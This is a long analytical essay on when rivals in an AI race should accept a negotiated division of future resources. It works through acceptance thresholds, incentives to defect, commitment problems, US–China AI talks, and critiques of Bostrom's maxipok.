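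Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, future people will remember it and have their own reasons to build it. An investment slump would be a poor guide to what happens over centuries. Her reply is convincing if people could reverse the halt whenever they chose, but much less so if automated enforcement could make it permanent.

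### Competitors outside the agreement

Those who sign a settlement may lose their lead to someone who doesn't. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, their competitors would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

For someone who places no value on an outsider's victory, losing to an outsider is as bad as catastrophe. If outsiders had a 10% chance of overtaking the signatories during the delay, an equal share under an otherwise safe settlement would be worth 45% instead of 50%. That would cancel the benefit of avoiding a 10% risk of catastrophe from racing.

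The danger of a settlement depends on who stays outside it and how fast they can develop AI. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down. Amodei likewise wants to keep export controls in place while the United States negotiates.

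Claims about the harm from falling behind also often lack enough support. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Racing for such an advantage could provoke a war that neither side's safety engineers could prevent.

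### When the settlement is the catastrophe

A settlement can avoid extinction and still ruin the future. Shulman and Armstrong thought verifying an agreement on AI would require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers throughout participating countries. A government could turn such a system against its opponents. The AI Futures Project concedes that regulation based on subjective risk assessments is less robust to government malice or incompetence.

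Racing can also lead to tyranny. Shulman and Armstrong warn that a single country with a monopoly on rapidly improving AI might establish permanent totalitarian rule. We therefore have to compare the chance of tyranny under racing with the chance under a settlement.

Suppose an even race carries a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, and that if the valuer's side wins, there is a 5% chance that its victory becomes a permanent tyranny. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.43. If a settlement prevents the AI catastrophe but has a 15% chance of creating a permanent tyranny that ruins both sides' shares, she needs a share of at least 50.3%. If the chance of tyranny is 15% either way, it cancels out and she should accept a 45% share.

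A risk-neutral linear valuer gains nothing from spreading the risk of tyranny across two separate governments, though many people would prefer this to one government so that a single tyrant could not ruin everything. If each half of the future separately had a 10% chance of falling to a tyrant, her expected loss would be the same as from a 10% chance of one tyrant taking it all. Dividing power helps her only if it makes tyranny less likely, for instance because people can leave a bad regime.

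An industry agreement could turn into a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of government intervention have a similar worry, that intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

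Ten years of inflated profits would hardly matter to a longtermist, but a small group that permanently divided future resources among its members could be catastrophic if it used them badly and nobody else could ever challenge the division. A temporary limit on the speed of AI development carries much less of this danger. However, it also leaves the signatories less certain of their shares, so they have more reason to keep competing.

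### Stopping alone and settling together

Much of the argument for racing is an argument against stopping while others continue. Alexander's essay *Against SURA* argues that "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" leaves no plan for what happens if the race goes on. This is his label for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop whether or not their rivals do, and that safety-minded employees should quit. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply to Buterin in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

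The careful leader's example shows why someone might refuse to stop alone and still want a settlement. The two sides again have even odds of finishing first, and the risk is 2% if her side does and 30% if the rival does. An equal settlement carries a 5% risk.

| Option | Value if only her side's resources count | Value if both sides would use resources equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Her side stops alone | 0 | 0.70 |
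| Both sides race | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Both sides settle equally | 0.475 | 0.95 |

Someone who thinks both sides would use resources equally well loses 14 points if the careful side drops out, but gains 11 if both settle. Because the rival is careless, she should prefer a settlement to racing, and racing to the careful side dropping out. Someone who cares only about her own side's resources should narrowly refuse an equal split, but would accept a 52% share.

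The threshold rule gives little support for stopping alone, because a party that stops alone has no promised share to compare with p(1 − r). Anthropic has made a similar point about danger. Downes (2026), commenting on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. Gan's model is slightly more favourable to stopping alone, because one laboratory's restraint lowers the total risk somewhat.

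Limited restraint has much smaller drawbacks. Parekh (2026), in an article on Amodei's "Pacing 2.0", reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The difference makes sense in a race, because a company that waits loses less ground when its competitors have to wait too.

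Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a pause that one company starts and ends if others don't follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own organisation and move staff to alignment and product work. The pause is an attempt to reach a joint settlement, so its value depends on how likely rivals are to respond.

Suppose that an even race carries a 20% risk, making it worth 0.40 to each side, and that an equal settlement with a 5% risk would be worth 0.475. If a failed pause lowered a company's chance of winning from 50% to 48%, resuming the race would be worth 0.384. The company should try the pause if it thinks the chance of reaching the settlement is above about 18%. If a failed pause would leave the company with nothing and unable to resume, that chance would have to exceed 84%.

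Irving concedes that a conditional pause may be no easier to get than an unconditional one, because the company must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are following. Stopping may also do more good than the threshold rule allows for. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that extreme versions could damage the fallback plan, but he expects reasonable ones to help even if the race continues. He also argues that people who quit and explain why can raise support for a global pause.

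## What makes a promised share secure

No court could make the United States or China honor a treaty that divides the future, so a promised share is secure only if neither party would ever do better by trying to seize the other's. The acceptance threshold p(1 − r)/(1 − c) assumes that both parties keep their agreement for as long as there is anything to divide, including the years when AI is changing the balance of power fastest.

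### The value of a deal that may fail

Let b be the probability that the agreement fails and the parties race after all. The valuer's side then wins with probability p′ if there is no catastrophe, and the race carries a risk of r′. The settlement risk c now covers only the case in which the agreement holds. The deal is worth

(1 − b)s(1 − c) + b × p′(1 − r′).

Suppose a safe settlement promises her half of everything but has a 30% chance of failing. If it fails, she expects a race with a 20% risk and puts her chance of winning at 30%, because the rival will probably have prepared for the break. The deal is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.422. An even race today with a 10% risk is worth 0.45, so she should refuse the deal. If today's race carried a 20% risk, it would be worth 0.40 and she should sign.

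With the same assumptions about the later race, these are the smallest shares she should accept:

| Chance that the agreement fails | Even race today, 10% risk | Even race today, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 40% |
| 10% | 47.3% | 41.8% |
| 30% | 54% | 46.9% |
| 50% | 66% | 56% |
| 70% | 94% | 77.3% |

Besides making failure less likely, she can protect herself by staying strong in case the deal collapses. If a collapse left her with a 50% chance of winning instead of 30%, the deal in the example would be worth 0.47, and she should sign even when today's race carries only a 10% risk. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* similarly argues that parties can accept some chance that a deal falls apart, especially if they have a robust way to recover what they staked.

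Most of what she loses in a collapse goes to her rival. With a 70% chance of winning the later race, the rival values the same deal at 0.518. The two values sum to 0.94, and the remaining 0.06 is the chance of a collapse that ends in catastrophe, b × r′. When today's race carries a 10% risk, the rival would accept as little as 40.3%, so the two could still agree to give her 54% or slightly more. But if each expects to be the victim of a surprise, both will demand 54%, and no split will satisfy them both.

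If an agreement collapses, the race that follows may also be more dangerous than the one it postponed, for instance if the collapse releases a large stock of idle chips. If the settlement itself is safe, the two sides gain from an agreement only if b × r′ is less than r, where b is the chance of collapse, r′ is the risk from racing after a collapse, and r is the risk from racing now. If r is 20% and r′ is 50%, the chance of collapse must be below 40%.

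### The temptation to defect

Under Aarne and Petrie's condition for a stable agreement, a linear party with a share s of a safe settlement gains by defecting when q(1 − r′) exceeds s, where q is its chance of winning the race, counting any head start, and r′ is the race's risk. If its share is half and the risk is 20%, it gains by defecting when q is above 62.5%.

| Risk of the race that follows | Chance of winning above which a linear party with half gains by defecting |
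|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 71.4% |
| 50% | Never |

This gives others reason to distrust linear valuers. In Forethought's 10,000-unit example, a party with logarithmic utility prefers an even split until its chance of winning passes 92.5%, even when racing carries no risk of catastrophe. With a 20% risk, it would never give up its half to race, provided it thinks catastrophe is at least as bad as defeat. By the formula that Roussel and colleagues use to convert a lead into a chance of winning, the logarithmic party would keep to the split until its lead was about five times the lead at which a linear party defects.

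Altruism may not reassure the rival. A linear longtermist with a 70% chance of winning would gain six percentage points of the future, or more than a billion galaxies, by defecting. She might well decide that so much good outweighs a promise. If she would keep her word anyway, she is a much better partner, but she has to convince her rival of this, and the rival knows that a less scrupulous person would make the same claim.

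Compensating one side for insecurity can make the agreement less secure. If the rival gives up six percentage points to reassure that side, the rival keeps a 44% share and gains by defecting once its chance of winning passes 55%.

The safety research that a settlement makes possible can also weaken the agreement. Linear parties keep to an equal split because a race would be dangerous, and years of research should reduce that danger. If the danger disappeared, a linear party with half would gain by defecting whenever its chance of winning exceeded 50%. The agreement therefore needs some other support by the time AI is safe.

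### When power is about to shift

Two rivals can agree about the odds and still fight. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Powell argues that because fighting is wasteful, there is always some deal that both sides prefer to it, even when they cannot divide what they are fighting over. But they lack a way to bind themselves to that deal. Linear rivals who held a lottery for control of the future would have the same problem, because the loser could refuse to hand anything over.

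Large, rapid shifts in power cause this *commitment problem*. Suppose A and B would have equal chances in a race that started now, but A would have an 80% chance of winning one that started in two years. Either race would carry a 20% risk. Racing now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% to each side. In two years, A will accept no less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which leaves B at most 36%. B should therefore race now, even though both sides would prefer an equal split that lasted. A can promise to honour that split, but B knows that A will later gain by breaking the promise.

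On these assumptions, B has a reason to race whenever waiting would raise A's chance of winning by more than r/(1 − r). This threshold is 25 percentage points at a 20% risk and about 11 at a 10% risk.

In an ordinary dispute, a rising power might compensate its rival in advance with money or territory. A linear longtermist would gain almost nothing from such compensation, so A would have to offer something that changes the odds of who controls the future, such as chips or access to its best models. Powell finds that bargaining over sources of future power can break down in the same way. His examples include Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967.

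Better information would not solve this problem. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, even though fighters usually learn each other's strength and resolve well before then. In 1939, Britain moved closer to war as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give him that.

### Whether fear is enough

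Fear of catastrophe might keep states in an agreement without an enforcer. Roussel and colleagues test this in a model where two states each choose once between pausing, with full safety, and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win. Pausing doesn't divide the prize, since one state still eventually wins. But a state that races while its rival pauses gains speed. In an even contest with the lower of their levels of technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

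The outcome depends on C, the loss from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Roussel and colleagues identify four "worlds". The last column shows the results of their formulas for an even contest in which the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

| World | What the states do | Cost of catastrophe (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Each pauses whatever the other does | Above 8.9 |
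| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not arise at even odds |

Two linear valuers count catastrophe as zero, so at even odds they are in Preemption. Racing against a paused rival is worth 0.82 × 0.85, or about 0.69, while continuing to pause is worth 0.5. With the same settings, the laggard would race no matter how far behind it was, and the leader would pause only if its chance of winning an ordinary race were above about 95%.

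Greater uncertainty about the technology could change this, because cutting corners would then give a state less of an advantage. But two evenly matched linear states could sustain a pause only if σ reached about 0.42 or the risk from racing were about 50%. The highest σ that Roussel and colleagues plot is 0.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. That may be true of governments that value survival far above victory, but the same arguments persuade a linear longtermist only if they raise her estimate of the risk.

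Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar condition in a model of two equally matched countries. Cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think the harm from hurrying outweighs the advantage of being first, though they may still hurry. This condition is hard to meet for a linear valuer, to whom being first may be worth nearly the whole future.

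### Restraint backed by the threat of racing

States that can respond to each other over time have another reason not to race. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can sustain a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. The threat is credible over a middle range of hazards, because once one firm races, the other is better off racing too.

The lower limit of that range is the hazard at which both firms start to gain from slowing down together. It equals (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α is the annual rate at which a firm's own development at top speed increases its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's development at top speed reduces them. The upper limit is (1 − g)α. Above it, the firms cannot sustain perpetual racing, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept going.

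If α is 8%, β is 3% and g is 0.5, the middle range runs from 2.5% to 4%. In a contest over fixed shares, each side gains mainly at the other's expense and β is close to α, so the lower limit falls towards zero. Even a small hazard then makes mutual restraint better for both. But the two may still race if the hazard is below the upper limit, which stays at (1 − g)α.

Delays in discovering a rival's hidden progress matter much more in such a contest, because a cheating firm keeps the lead it builds before it is discovered. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a constant 3% hazard, a 10% discount rate and a g of 0.5. Profits grow at the same rate in both rows when the firms advance together.

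| Effect of own development (α) | Effect of rival's development (β) | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 45% | 3.5 months |

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by embedding outside evaluators in the firms, such as staff from the testing organisation METR. At hazards above the upper limit, pacing can survive any delay. Patience can also help, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater hazards late in a race. That should favour longtermists, although patience makes no difference if the hazard is constant.

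The authors think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. The most doubtful part of that extension is the punishment for cheating. No lead in the model is ever decisive, so a firm that discovers cheating can always race in response. But a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage could prevent its rival from responding. This kind of restraint can therefore last only while each side is still able to punish the other.

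### Ways to hold the parties to a deal

Forethought's article on early agreements considers several ways to preserve or replace that ability. The simplest is *balanced growth*, in which both powers expand in proportion and answer small violations with small retaliations, so neither can gain a decisive lead in one move. The Cold War treaties on nuclear arsenals worked in roughly this way, with satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other, and AI powers might likewise preserve some means of disabling each other's systems.

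Linear parties would need an unusually precise balance of power. At a 20% race risk, an equal split holds only while each side's chance of a successful breakout stays below 62.5%, and nobody can measure such a chance to within a few points. The balance would also have to be guarded, and Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if permanent deterrence uses more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. If deterrence permanently absorbed a quarter of all resources, half of the future would be worth only 37.5% of the whole to a linear valuer, less than the 40% expected from an even race with a 20% risk. Mutual vulnerability could also lead to war, and a 0.1% annual chance of a war that ended in existential catastrophe would add up to 9.5% over a century.

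*Staged renegotiation* requires less trust at the start. The parties might divide only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica would be. The Forethought article warns that a party that has grown stronger will demand better terms at the next stage, and that this removes much of the benefit of agreeing early.

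This objection has less force for linear valuers, who lose nothing on average if the new terms follow the odds of winning and today's odds are the best guess at tomorrow's. But the first 20 years contain almost none of the value they care about, so the two sides would mainly compete for bargaining power at the next stage. If shares follow the odds, each percentage point a side adds to its chance of winning gains it about one percent of the future, and both sides may race to be stronger when the talks resume. A staged deal would therefore have to limit the growth of capabilities as well as divide resources.

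Advanced AI might also allow *commitment devices*. Each side could authorize AI systems to retaliate against violations, even when retaliation no longer served its interests. It could also install systems that would damage its own side if it broke the agreement. Suppose a linear party with half of a safe settlement gains a 90% chance of winning a race with a 20% risk. Defecting is then worth 72% of the future, so the device would have to destroy at least 31% of the winnings to deter it. If the device had only a 50% chance of working, it would have to destroy 61%. Trade sanctions would impose far smaller losses. The party would also have an incentive to disable the device secretly, so its rival would need to inspect it closely enough to be sure that it still worked.

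With *joint enforcement*, the two powers would build a military force strong enough to deter either of them and put it under AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. Historically, the main objection to such a force has been that whoever captured it would control everyone. Forethought's article suggests that the two sides could design the AI systems together, making them hard to tamper with and easy to verify. If they succeeded, the enforcer would stay impartial however far the odds shifted. But a flaw in its design could ruin both sides' shares at once, so joint enforcement might lower b but raise c.

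*Joint development* is meant to prevent the odds from shifting. Forethought's article cites a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI together, and compares deeper mergers to the European Union, whose early members combined their trade policy and other functions partly to make war less thinkable. Partners who share every advance cannot surprise each other with one. They still have to detect secret parallel projects and prevent either partner from taking the joint system for itself, but both tasks are easier if most of the chips and researchers are in one place.

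Arrangements that keep the odds even between linear parties suit them better than punishments do, because a punishment deters them only if it threatens a large fraction of the future. Joint development and close monitoring of computing power therefore look more useful than retaliation alone. Forethought's author is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though "more hopeful than not", and expects that several mechanisms could work together. Timing may be the hardest part, because the parties would have to sign before either pulled ahead, when most of the AI systems meant to enforce the deal would be untested or not yet built.

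### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about frontier AI, but they have not announced anything close to a settlement. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

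The American position has not been consistent. Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), while promoting the voluntary White House Accord with American companies. By November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to set up a channel for AI risk warnings and compare methods of testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

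Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of November 28, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

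None of the reported terms limits how fast either country develops AI or gives either a claim on what the other builds. An incident channel could still keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods might eventually help each judge the other's systems. These steps could make a later agreement less likely to fail, but they do not change the reward for getting ahead.

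BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Selling China more chips would strengthen it in every later negotiation, but withholding them gives it a reason to act before it falls further behind.

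## Maxipok and whether any safe settlement is good enough

Some longtermists would say that if settling is less likely than racing to end in existential catastrophe, humanity should settle, regardless of who gets the larger share. The best-known rule of this kind is *maxipok*. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) advises people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", and counts as OK "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe".

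Bostrom defends maxipok on expected-value grounds, so the defence ought to appeal to a risk-neutral linear valuer. Despite the similar name, maxipok has little in common with *maximin*, the cautious rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of catastrophe remains whatever anyone does, so Bostrom points out that maximin would have people act as if catastrophe were coming. Maxipok requires no such pessimism and no special dislike of risk.

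### Why safety matters more than speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays colonizing space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If people lived as simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

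Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the usable future is T years long and produces value at a steady rate, a delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of that value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it in expectation. If T is a billion years, it would take a delay of 10 million years to cancel out that gain. Bostrom therefore thinks utilitarians can replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!"

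On the same figures, a settlement that postponed superintelligence by ten years would lose one hundred-millionth of the future, or 200 galaxies out of 20 billion. For a linear longtermist, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would make up for that loss, provided other dangers did not build up in the meantime. She can therefore usually ignore the delay when comparing a settlement with a race.

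Bostrom compares *when* humanity spreads through space with *whether* it does, but an AI settlement also determines who controls the result. A risk-neutral longtermist can't ignore her share of the future, because giving up ten percentage points of it is as bad for her as waiting 100 million years for humanity to spread through space.

The size of the future doesn't help a risk-neutral longtermist choose between safety and a larger share of its resources, because a larger future raises the value of both in the same proportion. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live even if humanity never left Earth. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives, but an extra millionth of a percentage point of the future's resources would support just as many.

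Linear valuers who count only people alive today have an extra reason to reject slow settlements, because delay matters much more to them than to longtermists. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) analyzes when to launch superintelligence if only existing people count. About 170,000 people die every day, so a ten-year wait would mean about 620 million deaths, many of which a successful superintelligence might have prevented. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. When waiting makes the launch safer, some delay is often worthwhile, but usually less than ten years. Bostrom leaves the impersonal case for later work, so the paper doesn't withdraw his 2003 argument.

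### A safe offer worth refusing

Suppose a valuer must choose between an even race with a 10% risk of catastrophe and a safe settlement that offers her a 40% share. The chance of an OK outcome is 90% with the race and 100% with the settlement, so a follower of maxipok should accept the settlement. But if the valuer places no value on what the rival controls, the race is worth 0.45 to her and the settlement only 0.40, so she should refuse it.

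She might try to defend maxipok by counting the rival's victory as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition allows this, because it includes *flawed realization*, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The race would then have only a 45% chance of an OK outcome. But if keeping 40% of humanity's potential counts as OK, the settlement still has a 100% chance, so the case for settling under maxipok is even stronger than before. It would be equally strong if the offer fell to 20%, as long as that still counted as OK.

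She could instead treat any loss of more than half as a catastrophe. Then she would refuse 40%, but she would also refuse 49%, which is worth more to her than the race. To get every case right, she would have to draw the line at exactly 45%, which is the acceptance threshold, and move it whenever her odds or the risk changed.

### What the rival's share is worth

Maxipok and the threshold give different answers here because the valuer cares who controls the resources. Bostrom's argument assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, whenever they occur, and makes no exception for lives in galaxies that a rival controls. Let v be the value she places on a unit of resources the rival controls, relative to 1 for a unit her own side controls.

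Under a safe settlement, she gets s and values the rival's portion at (1 − s)v. If the two sides race and avoid catastrophe, she gets 1 with probability p and v with probability 1 − p. She should therefore settle when

s + (1 − s)v > (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)v).

If v is 0, the condition becomes the basic threshold, s > p(1 − r). If v is 1, the left side equals 1 however the parties divide the resources, and the right side is 1 − r, so she should accept any split. For values in between, solving for s gives

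s > p − r(p + (1 − p)v)/(1 − v).

A higher v reduces the share she needs for two reasons. A catastrophe destroys more of what she cares about, because the rival's victory would have been worth something too. She also loses only 1 − v on each unit she concedes, because the rival will do some good with it. In the even race with a 10% risk, she should insist on 45% when v is 0, 35% when v is 0.5, and only 5% when v is 0.8.

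| Value of the rival's resources (v) | 1% race risk | 10% race risk | 30% race risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 45% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 49.3% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.5 | 48.5% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 45.5% | 5% | Any share |
| 0.95 | 30.5% | Any share | Any share |
| 1 | Any share | Any share | Any share |

"Any share" in the table means that she would rather let the rival have everything than race. At even odds, she reaches that point when v is about 0.82 if the risk is 10%, and about 0.98 if the risk is 1%. Maxipok is therefore a reliable guide to safe offers when the race is very dangerous or the rival is nearly as good as her own side, but a poor one when the danger is small and the rival is only decent.

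If the settlement carries a risk c of its own, she can replace r in the formula with (r − c)/(1 − c). With a 20% risk from racing and 10% from settling, an evenly matched valuer with v = 0.5 needs a third of the resources. If v = 0.8, any share above zero is enough.

Rivals also find it easier to agree when they value each other's resources. If each values the other's resources v times as much as its own and they agree about the odds, the bargaining range is r(1 + v)/(1 − v) wide, where r is the risk from racing. At a 10% risk, the range is 10 percentage points when v is 0 and 30 when v is 0.5. If each rival instead puts its own chance of winning at 60%, no split satisfies both at the same risk when v is 0, but each would accept as little as 44% when v is 0.5.

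To estimate v, she has to predict what the rival would do with galaxies and then judge how good that would be. People who agree on the prediction may still disagree about how good the outcome would be. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think great futures must remain recognisably human with people who think they must be radically different from humanity today. If a rival planned to hand control to AI successors, people who wanted a human future might put v near zero, while people who hoped for a worthy successor to humanity might prefer that rival to their own government.

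Only the ratio between the two sides matters. In the earlier example of two countries that would devote 30% and 10% of their resources to ends she values, v is one-third. Her threshold is 49%, so she could accept an equal split that her government refused.

An agreement can also raise v, and Tomasik expects such gains to be possible whenever two value systems are not complete opposites. Suppose the rival's preferred use of resources is worth 0.1 to her. If the alternative is an even race with a 10% risk, she needs 43.9% of the resources to settle. If the rival also promises to use its share in ways worth 0.3 to her, she needs only 27.9%. A clause about how the rival treats digital minds, for example, might matter more to her than another ten percentage points of resources.

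### Safer but worse

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok can lead longtermists to do harm. They separate an action's effect on the chance of survival from its effect on how good a surviving future would be. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action and P₁ the chance with it. Let K₀ and K₁ be the expected value of the future in each case, given that no catastrophe happens. The action's overall impact is

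(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term *existential impact* and the second *trajectory impact*.

Their example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of all later civilisation by 5%. If a surviving future without this government is worth 1, forming it has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. The future is then worse in expectation, but a follower of maxipok should still support the government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

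The same calculation applies to the 40% offer. With the race as the baseline and v at 0, P₀ is 0.9, K₀ is 0.5, P₁ is 1 and K₁ is 0.4. The settlement has an existential impact of +0.05 and a trajectory impact of −0.10, so accepting leaves her 0.05 worse off overall. A higher v makes survival more valuable and reduces the loss from the smaller share.

| Value of the rival's resources (v) | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall |
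|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.05 | +0.025 |
| 0.8 | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| 1 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

She should accept the 40% offer once v exceeds one-third.

MacAskill and Assadi think the main defence of maxipok is an assumption they call *Dichotomy*. It holds that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and that no action can lead to anything in between. If so, the only way to improve the future is to make the valuable outcomes more likely. They quote a related point from Bostrom's 2013 reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures "vary continuously in the degree to which the trajectory is good".

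For a valuer who puts v at 0, a winner-takes-all race fits Dichotomy, because the future ends up worth either everything or nothing. But signing the settlement gives her a future worth 0.4, which is the kind of middling outcome that Dichotomy rules out.

### If good values win out

One defence of Dichotomy is that civilisations tend to improve until they are close to ideal. In the same 2013 reply, Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to an object being pulled in by a planet's gravity. On their reading, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve something like 90%.

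If the rival's civilisation would improve in this way, v is close to 1 and a linear valuer should accept almost any settlement that is safer than racing. But when the race risk is small, even a slight difference between the two sides gives her a reason to bargain over her share. Suppose her side would achieve everything possible and the rival would achieve 90% of it. In an even race, she should accept any share, however small, only if the race risk is above about 5%. If the risk is 1%, she should reject any share below 40.5%.

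One reason to expect convergence is that richer people spend more on wants that don't level off. Suppose a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral ends. f has diminishing returns, while g is roughly linear. For example, let f(x) = 100 ln x and g(y) = 0.001y. Another unit spent on herself adds 100/x, which drops below the 0.001 she would get from spending it on moral ends once she has spent 100,000 units on herself. If she owns 10 billion units, she will spend all but 0.001% of them on moral ends. So even a weak desire to do good could determine how a rich enough civilisation uses nearly all its resources.

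MacAskill and Assadi reply that those moral ends may not be good. People might use whole galaxies to build temples to their god. Selfish desires can also be linear in total even when they level off for each person. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive loses interest in more wealth once she is, but if many people want this, their combined demand for resources never ends. A dictator could also learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid arguments that might change his mind.

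Two rivals might not agree even after sincere moral inquiry. Forethought points out that ethics has many "free parameters". For example, two hedonistic utilitarians, who both want as much pleasure as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best.

*Beyond Maxipok* presents a more hopeful picture. Reaching a great future requires many correct decisions, which people are very unlikely to make by chance, so great futures come from systematically good decision-making processes. Once a society adopts such a process, it will probably get nearly everything right and keep the process in place. Most futures are therefore either great or worth relatively little, and the main exceptions are those in which different groups divide the cosmos. But a society that reflects carefully from a bad starting point could still end up pursuing something worthless, such as maximising the number of paperclips.

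On this picture, either side might end up producing almost nothing of value, and a risk-neutral valuer can estimate v from each side's chance of developing a good process. If her side has a 60% chance and the rival 45%, v is 0.75, meaning the rival's share is worth three-quarters as much to her as her own. In the even race with a 10% risk, she should then accept a 15% share of a settlement.

### If value has a ceiling

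A second defence of Dichotomy is that the value of the future has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a *common-sense utopia* of a hundred billion people at any one time, all free and wonderfully happy, with little suffering and a restored natural world. If the best possible future is only slightly better than this, most civilisations that survive and do reasonably well will come close to the limit. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* notes that on a linear view, by contrast, a mostly great future has to use almost all available resources.

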